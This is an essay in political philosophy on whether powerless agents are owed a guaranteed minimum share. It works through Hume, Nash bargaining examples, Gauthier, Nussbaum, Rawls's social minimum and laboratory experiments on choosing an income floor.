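# A guaranteed minimum share for agents with no bargaining power

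## What is owed to those with nothing to bargain with

Many theories of justice start from what people can do for one another, or from what each could get by refusing to take part. Some agents have interests but cannot repay a benefit or punish a harm. The usual examples are young children, people with severe disabilities, animals and future generations. Moral philosophers have long asked whether a fair division must set something aside for such agents, and on what grounds. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, gives this question a numerical form.

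The best-known statement of the problem is in section III of David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume imagined a rational species living among human beings, but so weak in body and mind that its members could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He argued that people would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but no duty of justice towards them. The creatures could own nothing that their masters wanted, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

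The passage belongs to a longer argument that justice has its sole origin in public utility. Hume varied the conditions of life and asked whether rules of property would still serve a purpose. Amid unlimited abundance nobody would bother to divide goods into private property, and after a shipwreck people may seize whatever keeps them alive. In both cases the rules become useless and so, on his view, cease to bind. He treated the weak creatures as another such case, because "no inconvenience ever results" from the power that people hold over them. That power causes the creatures plenty of inconvenience, but Hume was considering the utility of a public to which they do not belong.

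Membership depends on power, because the relevant equality, as Annette Baier identified it in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), is the ability to make others feel one's resentment. Hume's imagined creatures have reason, but that is not enough. He thought that animals were plainly in the same position as these creatures. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted to imagine the same of the native peoples they colonised, and had thrown off justice and even humanity in dealing with them. By his account, women usually escape this position because their social skill and charms allow them to break up the confederacy of men. They do so through leverage, meaning whatever an agent can offer, withhold or threaten to influence how others treat it. A powerless agent is one with interests but no leverage. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (2015), lists children, people with disabilities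 and future generations among those who might fit this description, depending on how one reads Hume's criteria.

### Gentleness without justice

The obvious objection is that a theory with this result is not a theory of justice. Peter Vanderschraaf calls this the Vulnerability Objection and directs it at theories of mutual advantage, on which justice consists of terms that leave every party better off than having no agreement. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, describes a similar worry that when a theory justifies principles by agreement, the justification applies only to those capable of agreeing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice, limiting justice to participants in cooperation risks excluding seriously disabled people, isolated communities and future generations. Some theorists accept such exclusions, including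 David Gauthier, who derived morality from a bargain.

Robert Sugden (2021) defends Hume in *Hume's Theory of Justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, relying on the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* rather than the *Enquiry*. For Hume, justice is the customary name for a particular set of rules about property, its transfer and promises. Duties outside that set can be just as strict. A father must look after his children, and a rich man must give those in need a share of what he can spare. Sugden adds that a duty of humanity could even have the force of law, since every parish in eighteenth-century Britain was legally required to relieve its destitute inhabitants. Cruise makes a similar distinction in *Hume's Account of the Scope of Justice*. Duties of justice are reciprocal, in that each person must follow a convention when, and only when, the other participants do. The duty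 to wade into a pond and save a drowning child does not depend on any convention.

This answers the charge that Hume left the weak with no moral claim, but it does less to settle how much they get. "Gentle usage" doesn't specify an amount, and in the *Enquiry* the weak must immediately give up whatever the strong covet.

A model that Sugden discusses shows how the weak might do better. In each round of a repeated game, one worker in a group, chosen at random, falls sick, and the others decide whether to pay into a collection. Each follows a rule of helping any sick worker in good standing. A worker who fails to pay when the rule requires it loses his good standing until he next makes a required payment. If the game is likely enough to continue, paying is in each worker's interest so long as the others pay. The rule can be extended to members who fall sick as often as anyone but can never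 contribute, by always counting them as in good standing. The amended rule is also stable, provided these members are not too large a part of the group.

Vanderschraaf concludes that duties to the vulnerable can form part of justice as mutual advantage. Sugden disagrees, arguing that self-interest would never produce an agreement between one person who can give aid and another who cannot. He thinks that people extend an existing practice to the vulnerable out of habit or humanity, and that self-interest then helps to sustain it. Sugden seems right about the source of the protection. A worker who refuses to help a vulnerable member loses the other workers' future help. The vulnerable therefore depend on the other workers' leverage, and the rule that excludes them is also stable.

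### Three agents and a hundred units

Bargaining theory makes it possible to quantify this. For example, suppose three agents, A, B and C, all want the same good. Working alone, A produces 40 units and B produces 20. Together, A and B produce 100. C adds nothing to what anyone else can make.

| Who works together | Units produced |
|---|---|
| A alone | 40 |
| B alone | 20 |
| C alone | 0 |
| A and B | 100 |
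| A and C | 40 |
| B and C | 20 |
| A, B and C | 100 |

A and B gain 40 units by cooperating and have to decide how to divide them. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a general answer. He represented each party's preferences with utilities, numbers that are higher for prospects the party likes better. Choices between gambles determine how far apart the numbers are. If someone finds a sure outcome as good as a coin toss between two others, its utility lies halfway between theirs. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer. Nash set each party's zero at the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they don't agree.

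Nash set conditions on a solution. No other available bargain may be better for both parties. If the situation is symmetrical, both must gain equally. If the parties would settle on a bargain from a wide range of options, they must also settle on it from any narrower range that still contains it. Since the scales used to measure each party's gains are arbitrary, stretching one of them must not change the bargain. The only rule that satisfies all these conditions is to choose the outcome that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible.

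Suppose that utility is linear in units, so that each further unit is worth as much to an agent as the one before. Write a and b for what A and B receive. They choose a and b to maximise

(a − 40) × (b − 20), where a + b = 100.

The two gains add up to 40, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each therefore gains 20, which gives A 60 and B 40. The product is 20 × 20 = 400, whereas a 50–50 split would give only 10 × 30 = 300. A gets more because A would do better than B without a deal. If A could make 60 alone, the division would be 70 and 30, even though the pair would produce no more than before.

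The gains are equal here because both parties measure utility in the same units. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap small possessions without money, and the best bargain raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5. Doubling the numbers on Jack's scale would leave the bargain unchanged, so these figures don't show that Bill did better. The solution involves no comparison of how much a good matters to different people. Even if C were starving and A only wanted a second helping, that fact in itself would not enter the calculation.

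The calculation excludes C because Nash considered only situations in which both parties could gain, and A and C together produce exactly what A produces alone. So A gets 60, B gets 40, and C gets 0.

How troubling C's zero is depends on what the solution is for. Nash described it both as what rational bargainers should expect and as a "fair bargain". A forecast that C will get nothing doesn't justify that outcome. But if the solution is an account of fairness, it repeats Hume's conclusion that justice owes nothing to the powerless, and leaves out his requirement that they be treated gently.

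Hume's creatures are in a weaker position than C. Nash assumed that neither party could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. If C had found 5 units on a beach, C could keep them under that assumption, but under Hume's conditions A could take them.

### What a veto is worth

Nash worked with two parties, but his solution extends to any number. If C's consent is also required, then unless all three agree, A and B must work separately and C gets nothing. The disagreement point is therefore 40 for A, 20 for B and 0 for C. Splitting the gain of 40 equally adds 13.3 to each, so A gets 53.3, B gets 33.3 and C gets 13.3.

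C is no more productive than before, but C's refusal would now deprive the other two of everything they gain by cooperating, so C gets 13.3 for agreeing. That amount depends on how much the others stand to lose. If A and B could make only 70 together, the gain would be 10 and C's veto would bring in 3.3, however badly C needed more. Someone also has to enforce the veto, because A and B would each be 6.7 units better off if they ignored it. An agent with an enforceable veto has leverage, which powerless agents by definition lack.

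The veto disappears once A and B can leave together. Vohra and Ray (2025) point out in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* that most applications of Nash's theory count only what individuals get by leaving alone. They let groups leave too, and a group blocks an agreement if it can secure strictly more for every member. If an agreement gives C one unit, A and B are left with 99, but they can leave and share 100 so that both are better off. The same holds for any positive amount, so only agreements that give C nothing survive.

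Vohra and Ray also require a breakaway group to divide its product by the same Nash rule, so A and B can credibly threaten only to leave and split 60 to 40. With disagreement payoffs of 40, 20 and 0, the symmetric version of their rule now allows 60 for A, 30 for B and 10 for C, or 50, 40 and 10. Under the first division, B would like to leave, but A gets 60 either way and has no reason to go along. C's 10 units depend on B being unable to offer A 61. If B can make that offer, A accepts, B keeps 39 instead of 30, and C again gets nothing.

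### Being counted, having a weight, receiving a floor

People who object to C getting zero may be asking for quite different things. The least demanding request is that C be counted, meaning that C's interests enter the decision at all. Suppose A and B can produce their 100 units in two ways that are equally good for both of them, but one poisons C's water. If they choose the clean method for C's sake, they have counted C without giving anything up.

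A positive weight is a stronger requirement. A weight is the number that multiplies an agent's utility in a social sum or in another agent's preferences. If C's weight is above zero, a large enough benefit to C can justify some loss to A or B. But C's share, meaning the resources C ends up with, can still be zero when others turn resources into utility more efficiently.

Only a floor, a minimum that a rule must secure for each agent before it pursues anything else, guarantees a share. An equal minimum share sets the same floor for everyone, whatever each contributes. If the floor is 10, it binds only for C, because A and B already have more than that without any help. A and B set aside 10 of their 100 units for C and bargain over the other 90, which leaves a gain of 30 to divide. A gets 55, B gets 35 and C gets 10.

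The drawback is that C's amount no longer varies with what the others stand to lose. If A and B could make only 70 together, a floor of 10 would absorb their whole gain from cooperating. With the original figures, if the rule took C's share only from what A and B produce jointly, any floor above 40 would make them prefer to work apart.

A floor is also an incomplete rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that sufficiency principles, which require that everyone have enough, don't specify what to do with the surplus, or what to do when there is too little to bring everyone up to the threshold. In the example, the Nash solution divides the surplus, but another rule could do so just as well.

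Hume granted that unequal division takes more satisfaction from the poor than it gives to the rich. He still rejected perfect equality, because differences in skill and effort would soon make people unequal again, and preventing this would require constant inspection and an authority liable to become tyrannical. These objections are weaker against a modest floor, which leaves people free to become unequal above it, but they still partly apply because someone must collect C's 10 units from A and B.

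A and B lose by granting a floor, and C cannot make them grant it, so the case for one cannot depend on C's leverage. One reason is impartiality, since people who did not know whether they would be A, B or C would have reason to protect C's position. Another is that C may have as good a claim as anyone to land, minerals and other resources that nobody made. A and B also have a self-interested reason to grant a floor as insurance, because either may one day face someone far stronger. Moral uncertainty is a reason for people who doubt that they owe C anything but think they could be wrong. Finally, A and B may care what happens to C, which is the only protection that Hume's creatures had.

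## Gauthier's bargain and the people it leaves out

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this kind of bargain. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he asked whether people who care only about getting what they want would have any reason to accept moral limits on how they pursue it. He concluded that they would, but only in their treatment of people they can expect to gain from working with, which leaves out C.

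### Why self-interested people keep agreements

Gauthier started from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated than if both did. A and B face this problem if they agree to divide their 100 units 60 to 40 and each can secretly hold back work. Suppose that if only one of them cheats, the cheat gains 10 units and the other ends up with 10 fewer than he or she would have made working alone.

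| | B keeps the deal | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | A 60, B 40 | A 30, B 50 |
| A cheats | A 70, B 10 | A 40, B 20 |

If B keeps the deal, A gets 70 by cheating and 60 by keeping it. If B cheats, A gets 40 by cheating and 30 by keeping the deal. B also does better by cheating, whatever A does. So if both always take the better option, A ends up with 40 and B with 20, the same as they would have made alone.

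Gauthier's solution was for agents to choose a general disposition instead of deciding each time whether to cheat. A "constrained maximiser" keeps agreements with people who seem likely to keep theirs. This disposition benefits those who have it because others can partly tell who lacks it and refuse to deal with them. In a simplified version, B always recognises an honest partner and detects a dishonest one with probability d. An honest A gets 60. A dishonest A gets 70 if undetected and 40 if detected, which averages 70 − 30d. A therefore does better by being honest when d is above one third.

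A has no such reason to be honest with C. If B refuses to work with A, A loses 20 units, but if C refuses, A loses nothing.

### Where the bargaining starts

Before A and B can bargain, they need to know what each of them already has. The economist James Buchanan started from what people would hold without any agreement, including what they had taken by force. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, notes that Gauthier rejected this starting point because it represents "the effects of power". If A could seize half of B's 20 units whenever they failed to agree, the disagreement point would be 50 units for A and 10 for B. An equal split of the gain would then give A 70 and B 30, so A would get 10 extra units because it could steal from B.

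Gauthier ruled this out with a condition adapted from John Locke, who thought people could take natural resources for themselves if they left enough for others. Under Gauthier's Lockean proviso, people may not improve their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's, except to avoid worsening their own. Someone's situation is worsened if it is worse than they could have expected had the other person been absent. Pushing a man into a river therefore worsens his situation, but walking past a man who is already drowning does not, because he would have been drowning anyway. The proviso gives people exclusive rights to their own bodies and abilities. It also lets them take land out of common use if this leaves others at least as well off as before.

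If the proviso covers C, it offers some protection. A may not take the 5 units that C found on a beach, because C would have had them in A's absence. If A and B poison C's water, they must compensate C. But if A fences off the beach and earns 30 units from it, A owes C only the 5 that C can no longer collect. As Lehning explains, the proviso requires full compensation for a loss, which is less than the market price. And if C starves while A and B have 100 units, the proviso doesn't require them to help, because they haven't made C worse off than C would have been without them.

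C may not get even this much. Gauthier required people to come to the bargain without having taken advantage of anyone else, "or, more precisely, of any other co-operator", and C is not a co-operator. He also wrote that among unequals one party may benefit most by coercing the other, and that on his theory that party would have no reason to refrain. On this reading, the proviso protects B from A but leaves C as exposed as Hume's weak creatures. A more generous reading would protect C from theft too, but Gauthier would then have to explain why a self-interested A should comply.

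Gauthier may have conceded more than he intended about natural resources. He accepted that if all goods were in fixed supply, people should take only an equal share. Lehning points out that the supply of land is more or less fixed. By his own reasoning, Gauthier should have sided with Hillel Steiner, who combines self-ownership with an initially equal division of natural resources. C would then own a third of the land and could charge A and B rent for it. This would give C some bargaining power, as long as someone enforced C's title.

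### Measuring concessions

Gauthier divided the gains from cooperation by a rule called minimax relative concession. Each person begins by claiming as much as possible without pushing anyone else below their starting point. A could claim the whole gain of 40, making 80 in total, and B could claim 60. These claims add up to 140 and only 100 units exist, so both must give something up. A person's relative concession is the fraction of the claimed gain that he or she gives up:

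(claim − amount received) / (claim − starting point).

The rule is to make the largest relative concession as small as possible. If A receives a and B receives b, where a + b = 100, their concessions are

(80 − a) / 40 and (60 − b) / 40.

At 60 and 40, both concessions equal one half. Moving a unit from one person to the other would raise the loser's concession above one half, so this split is the best one under the rule.

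Nash's solution gives the same division in this case, but it doesn't always agree with Gauthier's rule. Suppose that A has no use for more than 70 units. Nash's division would stay at 60 and 40, because that option is still available. Under Gauthier's rule, A's opening claim falls from 80 to 70, and the division becomes about 57 and 43. A gets less because it can claim less, even though it would have received only 60 without the limit.

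Gauthier limited each person's claim to the part of the gain they help produce, because the others would rather exclude anyone who demanded more. A and B make 100 units without C, so C's claim and starting point are both zero. C's relative concession would then be zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so C is not really a party to the bargain. Without the limit, C could claim the whole gain of 40 and would receive 13.3 units, the same as with an enforceable veto. If C's help raised the total from 100 to 101, C could claim that one unit even with the limit and would receive about half of it.

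Gauthier stated this consequence openly. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". His theory excludes them because they have nothing to offer, not because they cannot negotiate. Eggers points out in *Applied ethics* that modern contractarians have a purely hypothetical agreement in mind, so nobody has to be capable of actually consenting. Gauthier even imagined an ideally rational self representing each person in the bargain, so that nobody would gain from being a better negotiator. C's representative would argue as well as A's but would have nothing to offer. Lehning thinks it ad hoc to cancel out differences in bargaining skill while letting differences in productive ability decide the result.

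### Who decides what counts as a contribution

Allen Buchanan, in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), objected that how much people can contribute depends on the form of cooperation their society adopts. A person who cannot read may be fully productive on a farm but almost useless in an office. Lehning quotes a related remark by the philosopher G. A. Cohen that in a world of isolated individuals, nobody would watch the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky play, and he would live by picking fruit like everyone else.

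For example, A and B might have a second method of production that C could also use. All three would produce 95 units with it, while A and B alone would produce 80. If everyone had to use this method, C could claim 15 units, and Gauthier's rule would give 54.4 to A, 34.4 to B and 6.2 to C. But A and B get 60 and 40 from their usual method, so they keep using that one, and C counts as unable to contribute.

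Gauthier could reply that A and B have done nothing wrong. They would produce less by switching, and under the proviso they need not make C better off. This reply is consistent with his theory, but it means C gets nothing partly because of a decision A and B made to suit themselves. Buchanan thought this decision was itself a question of justice, which a theory that rewards only contributions within an existing scheme can't settle.

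His argument doesn't help an agent who could not contribute under any scheme. For such cases he relied on what he called subject-centred justice, in which individuals' basic claims to resources depend on features such as their needs, not on what they can do for others.

### Impartiality and disability

The starting points of 40 and 20 are stipulated, and Brian Barry doubted that anyone could find out how real people would fare without any social cooperation. His more basic objection, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), was to mutual advantage itself. He contrasted it with justice as impartiality, which requires rules to be acceptable to everyone from a standpoint that gives no weight to bargaining power. From that standpoint, C could reasonably object to getting nothing out of 100 units, and C's weakness would hardly give A grounds to object to getting 55 instead of 60. People usually think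 that justice matters most when power is very unequal, but on Gauthier's view it no longer applies when the inequality is extreme.

I find Barry more convincing about what people mean by justice.

Barry's account assumes, though, that A wants to be able to justify the division to C. Barry thought most people have this desire, but Gauthier was trying to give reasons to those who don't.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), objected that contract theories conflate the people who choose the principles of justice with the people those principles protect. Someone who cannot take part in choosing principles can still be owed justice. Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, examine an earlier version of her argument from a series of lectures. Nussbaum considered letting trustees choose on behalf of people who cannot take part, but feared that trustees with a stake in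 the bargain would put their own interests first.

Nussbaum's alternative starts from a list of capabilities, the things people need to be able to do and be to live with dignity. A just society must bring everyone up to a threshold for each one. This is a floor, but not an equal minimum share of resources, because a wheelchair user may need more to get to work than someone who can walk. Ten units might be plenty for one C and far too little for another. She also thought animals have claims of justice to a life suited to their kind.

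Silvers and Francis worry that if the standard is what is normal for the species, society may come to pity people who can't reach it, or press them to undergo painful and risky treatment. Silvers and Francis would prefer disabled people to help shape the terms of cooperation, so they try to repair contract theory instead of replacing it.

### Could a contract include C?

The simplest fix is to let A and B care about C. Gauthier assumed that bargainers take no interest in one another's interests because he wanted to show that morality doesn't depend on affection. But a contract theory doesn't need this assumption, and Silvers and Francis note that in some versions people pursue whatever matters to them, including the good of others. If B is C's mother and gives C 8 of her 40 units, A has 60, B has 32 and C has 8. C's share comes entirely from B, and Eva Kittay has pointed out that family caregivers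 may come to share the low status of the people they look after. C still gets nothing if neither A nor B cares about C.

Another reply, which Silvers and Francis attribute to Andrews Reath and to Lawrence Becker, who wrote *Reciprocity, Justice, and Disability* (2005), is that anyone may become disabled. Rational bargainers would provide for the chance that they, or people they love, will one day be unable to work. If A and B each have a one in ten risk of becoming disabled, they may well agree to give 10 units to whichever of them does. But covering C as well would take another 10 units from them and insure neither of them against anything. Gauthier drew the line in much the same place, since he thought that old people had earned their care by working earlier in life. The argument is better for people not yet born, because A and B can't be sure that their own future child won't be like C.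 It doesn't support a share for animals, because no bargainer is at risk of becoming one.

Silvers and Francis go further and question whether a social contract has to be a bargain. They think it is more like a way of building trust. They recall Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. The one with the later crop would have to help first and then depend on his neighbour's goodwill, a position many disabled people are always in. He doesn't trust his neighbour, so he refuses. Distrust also makes more work, since people must then negotiate and enforce every rule.

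C can matter a great deal to this kind of trust. When B treats A honestly, A cannot tell whether B is reliable or only wants to keep working together. A learns more about B's reliability if B also keeps a promise to C, who cannot reward or penalize B. C can also take part directly, because small children and most people with severe intellectual disabilities can give trust and withdraw it.

How much C would receive depends on how much A and B gain by treating C well. Suppose that doing so would save them 15 units on checking up on each other. They could then give C 10 and still come out 5 ahead. If the saving were only 6, the same gift would leave them 4 worse off, and if they could reassure each other in a way that used fewer units, the saving would give them no reason to give C anything. Silvers and Francis would not base their argument on a calculation like this, because they expect a culture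 of trust to make people care more about others. If that doesn't happen, C's share would depend on such calculations.

Their evidence is also somewhat indirect. They quote the legal scholar Dan Kahan, who reports that people contribute to public goods when they see others doing so. That concerns how contributors respond to one another, and doesn't establish that A will trust B less for neglecting an outsider. The Europeans Hume described abandoned justice towards the peoples they colonised but kept trading among themselves.

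An account based on trust also leaves some people out. Silvers and Francis accept that people in deep comas presumably cannot trust. They think humans owe trustworthiness only to animals in a position to trust them, which covers pets but not most wild animals. On their account, even the injustice of eating animals depends on how it affects trust. *The Capacity to Trust as a Contractual Basis for Robust Moral Status*, a chapter of *The Disabled Contract*, nevertheless rates theirs as the best contractarian argument for including people with severe intellectual disabilities. *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, a summary of the same book, concludes that such strategies either fail to secure a robust moral status for these people or make it derivative or contingent.

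The remaining option is to broaden what counts as a contribution. Becker defends a generous form of reciprocity, in which a fitting return need not match the benefit received. Christie Hartley counts taking part in relationships as a contribution, even when it produces nothing that anyone could sell. If B values C's company at 5 units, C adds 5 to the total, and Gauthier's rule would give C about 2.4. C would lose that share if B moved away or lost interest. A theorist could avoid this by counting C as a contributor whether or not anyone benefits from C's presence. But C would then qualify by having a life that can go well or badly, which is much closer to Buchanan's subject-centred justice than to reciprocity.

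## Rawls's social minimum and experiments on choosing a floor

About thirty years before Gauthier's book, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite tried to settle a question of fairness with bargaining theory. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), he imagined two musicians, Luke and Matthew, who can hear each other play and have only the same hour free each evening. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet. Each would most like to play while the other is silent, but Luke prefers silence to both of them playing at once, and Matthew prefers the opposite. Braithwaite's solution gave Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

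Braithwaite didn't use Nash's rule, but Nash's rule shows where Matthew's extra evenings come from. Count an evening of playing alone as 1 for the player and an evening of listening as 0. Suppose that without an agreement both men play every night, which is worth 0.2 to Matthew and 0 to Luke. If Matthew gets a fraction p of the evenings and Luke gets the rest, they choose p to maximise

(p − 0.2) × (1 − p).

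The answer is 0.6, so Matthew plays three evenings in five, which is close to Braithwaite's figure. He gets more than half only because he minds the noise less.

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He changed the example so that Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke is playing too. An evening of noise is then worth 1 to Matthew, as much as an evening alone, so he has nothing to gain from an agreement. Luke wants to play as much as before, but he has lost all his leverage. Matthew can play every night, and Braithwaite's approach would count this as fair.

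Rawls thought Braithwaite was wrong to take the musicians' circumstances and preferences as given without asking whether they were a morally acceptable starting point. Rawls proposed hiding the starting points from the people making the agreement. Gauthier later used his proviso to try to exclude some bad starting points, such as those created by theft.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose their society's basic principles from an "original position" behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, tastes or generation. Someone who might turn out to be either musician can't hold out for extra evenings, because a threat is useful only to someone who knows he can carry it out. Everyone also has the same information, so an argument that persuades one person should persuade them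 all.

Rawls returned to this point in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), writing that the conditions for a fair agreement must "eliminate the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time within any society" (quoted in Otsuka, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, 2025). In *Social Position and Distributive Justice*, Swope, Cadigan and colleagues gave people in an experiment different amounts of money and different degrees of control over the final division. Although nobody had earned these advantages, the results were consistent with Rawls's view that people expect a larger share when they have more resources and power.

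The veil doesn't determine which principle people would choose. Suppose they have to pick one of three economies, each with three groups of equal size.

| Economy | Worst off | Middle | Best off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 60 | 100 | 56.7 |
| Y | 25 | 50 | 70 | 48.3 |
| Z | 30 | 40 | 45 | 38.3 |

If these numbers measure utility, maximising average utility means choosing X. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people behind a veil would adopt this rule. Rawls argued for the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Following it means choosing Z. In his theory, the principle applies only after equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity are in place. A compromise is to maximise the average once everyone has reached a floor. A floor of 20 rules out X, and Y has the higher average of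 the other two.

Moving from X to Y gives the worst-off group 15 more and reduces the total by 25. Moving from Y to Z gives that group only 5 more and reduces the total by 30. The difference principle requires both moves, and would still require the second even if the other groups lost far more.

The compromise depends heavily on where the floor is. With a floor of 10 or less, it selects X, as average utility does. With any floor above 25, it selects Z, and no economy can meet a floor above 30.

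The result also changes if the numbers measure resources instead of utility. Suppose that doubling a person's resources always adds the same amount of utility, so an extra unit adds more utility for someone who has 10 than for someone who has 60. Average utility is then highest where the product of the three figures is largest. The products are 60,000 for X, 87,500 for Y and 54,000 for Z, so maximizing average utility selects Y without any floor.

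### Promises people can keep

Rawls's case against X relies on what he called the strains of commitment. People in the original position choose once and for all and must be able to live by their choice whoever they turn out to be, so they "cannot enter into agreements that may have consequences they cannot accept". Waldron (2015), in *The strains of commitment*, notes that on some readings this constraint is key to Rawls's argument against utilitarianism, because maximising average utility could require some people to bear great deprivation so that others gain more. If 10 units aren't enough to live on, nobody could promise in good faith to accept X.

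This argument doesn't decide between Y and Z. Rawls made that comparison in the *Restatement*. He gave the name "restricted utility" to a rule that protects basic liberties and fair opportunity, guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises average utility. He accepted that he could not reject this rule by pointing to intolerable outcomes, since the minimum would prevent them.

One of Rawls's objections was that restricted utility is indeterminate. Citizens would have to compare one another's utilities to know whether their government was following it, and they would probably disagree about the results. They would also have to agree on the level of the minimum. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls had suspected that people who set the minimum by intuition might be using the difference principle without realising it. If they keep raising the floor until a further rise would hurt the people at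 the bottom, they will end up at Z.

His other objections concern what restricted utility demands of the worst-off group. Someone who gets 25 in Y could have had 30 in Z, and the loss is justified by gains of 10 or 25 units to people who already had more. Rawls thought this relied too much on sympathy from the people with least reason to feel it. The difference principle also demands a sacrifice, since the best-off group has 45 in Z and could have had 70. Rawls thought this group could accept its loss more easily, because its members have been luckier in their talents and upbringing and still end up with more than anyone else. Otsuka remarks that this reciprocity-based defence of the difference principle has received surprisingly little attention compared with the arguments in Rawls's first book.

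Rawls also distinguished two ways people might fail to keep their commitment. If they lack the means for a decent life, they may become resentful and ready to rebel. A guaranteed minimum can prevent this. But people who have enough to live on may still feel left out, withdraw from public life and stop regarding their society's principles as their own. Rawls thought a minimum based on basic needs would not prevent that.

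This is partly a factual claim, and Rawls offered little evidence for it. It's hard to believe that 5 units would turn a loyal citizen into a cynical one. A better version of the argument is that people might resent a rule that lets others gain at their expense, even if the amount is small.

Jeremy Waldron had already defended a need-based minimum in *John Rawls and the Social Minimum* (1986). According to Pomona College's *Rawls and a social minimum*, lecture notes on his article, Waldron argued that the finality of the choice and the strains of commitment lead more naturally to such a minimum. Rawls had not explained why people would need as much as the difference principle gives them in order to keep their word. Basing the floor on need also means its level isn't arbitrary. If people require 20 units for food, shelter and medicine, a society that leaves them with 10 can't reasonably expect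 them to respect other people's property.

Pomona College's *What About a Social Minimum?* describes Waldron's standard as absolute and Rawls's as relative. In a society rich enough to give everyone ten times what they need, the difference principle would still require any inequality to benefit the worst-off group, but Waldron's minimum would require only that everyone's needs be met. The difference principle also still applies in a society too poor to meet those needs. If people need 35 units, it still selects Z, even though none of the three economies can guarantee everyone 35.

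Waldron seems to have the better argument about the strains of commitment, because desperation is what makes a promise impossible to keep. Rawls's separate appeal to reciprocity doesn't depend on anyone being desperate.

### People missing from the original position

None of this settles what C is owed. Rawls assumed that all citizens are fully cooperating members of society over a complete life, and he postponed the question of people with severe disabilities. Behind his veil, people don't know how talented they are, but they know that they can work and take part. The worst-off group in X, Y and Z therefore consists of people with low incomes and few prospects, not people who can contribute nothing. No one has to consider C's position, which is part of what Nussbaum objected to.

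The veil of ignorance could also hide from people whether they are able to cooperate. In the earlier example, A, B and C receive 60, 40 and 0 under the Nash solution, and 55, 35 and 10 with a floor of 10. A person with an equal chance of being any of them would receive 33.3 units on average in both cases, but the floor raises the worst outcome from 0 to 10. If redistribution didn't affect how much A and B produced, the difference principle would give everyone 33.3.

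The strains of commitment, however, are a poor reason to extend the veil. C can't break the agreement, so nobody has to worry about whether C will keep it. If the reason for a floor is that desperate people rebel, only those with the leverage to rebel get one, and C gets nothing. Rawls could reply that the argument is about good faith, and that people shouldn't accept terms they couldn't bear, even if they would be powerless to resist. But this protects C only if the people choosing think they might be C, and Rawls's assumption rules that out. Need is a more promising basis for C's claim, as long as it counts for its own sake and not because of what people in need might do.

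### Five students and a secret ballot

Rawls and Harsanyi each used introspection to work out what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and reached different conclusions. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, put the question to groups of students instead. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) combines the early results with further experiments in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

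Each group had five students. They first read about four rules: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average income, maximise the average while guaranteeing a floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Anyone who chose a floor or a limit on the gap had to specify the amount. The students then had to pass a test on the rules. In most versions of the experiment, each student next made four practice choices. The first choice used these yearly incomes.

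| Highest income | Lowest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $6,000 | $26,000 |
| $35,000 | $10,000 | $23,500 |
| $28,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| $25,000 | $13,000 | $19,000 |

After choosing a rule, the student drew a slip from a bag, which assigned him or her to one of five income classes. The experimenters paid $1 for every $10,000 of income. A student who drew the lowest class earned 60 cents after choosing the highest average and $1.30 after choosing the highest minimum. The slip also showed what other rules would have paid.

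The group then spent about 25 minutes on average discussing which rule should govern a larger payment. The students could propose rules of their own, and in most cases they had to agree unanimously by secret ballot. They didn't know which income distributions were available. If they agreed, the experimenters picked a distribution that fitted their rule and randomly assigned each student to an income class within it. Otherwise, the experimenters picked from all the distributions at random.

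Of the 88 groups that had to make a decision, 81 reached one.

| Rule chosen | Groups | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average above a floor | 63 | 78% |
| Highest average | 10 | 12% |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 7 | 9% |
| Highest minimum | 1 | 1% |

The seven groups that failed to agree were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly made them vote after five minutes and didn't let them resume the discussion.

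The floor remained the most common choice when the experimenters made the practice incomes more unequal. Four of six groups also chose it in a version that never mentioned justice. In another version, each student started with a $40 credit and the group chose how to distribute losses from it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected this to make students more concerned about the worst outcome. But none of the 16 groups that did this with the original practice incomes chose the highest minimum, and five chose the highest average.

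Groups differed much more in the floor they set than in the rule they chose. The mean floor was $10,269 in Manitoba, $10,983 in Maryland and $11,272 in Florida, slightly above the $10,000 that the researchers took as a rough poverty line. In Poland it was $19,733. Individual groups set floors as low as $2,000 and as high as $24,000. Location and the students' general support for redistribution together explained 57 per cent of the variation. Rawls had doubted that people behind a veil could agree on a level for the minimum. Members of the same group usually could, though the amount varied widely between groups.

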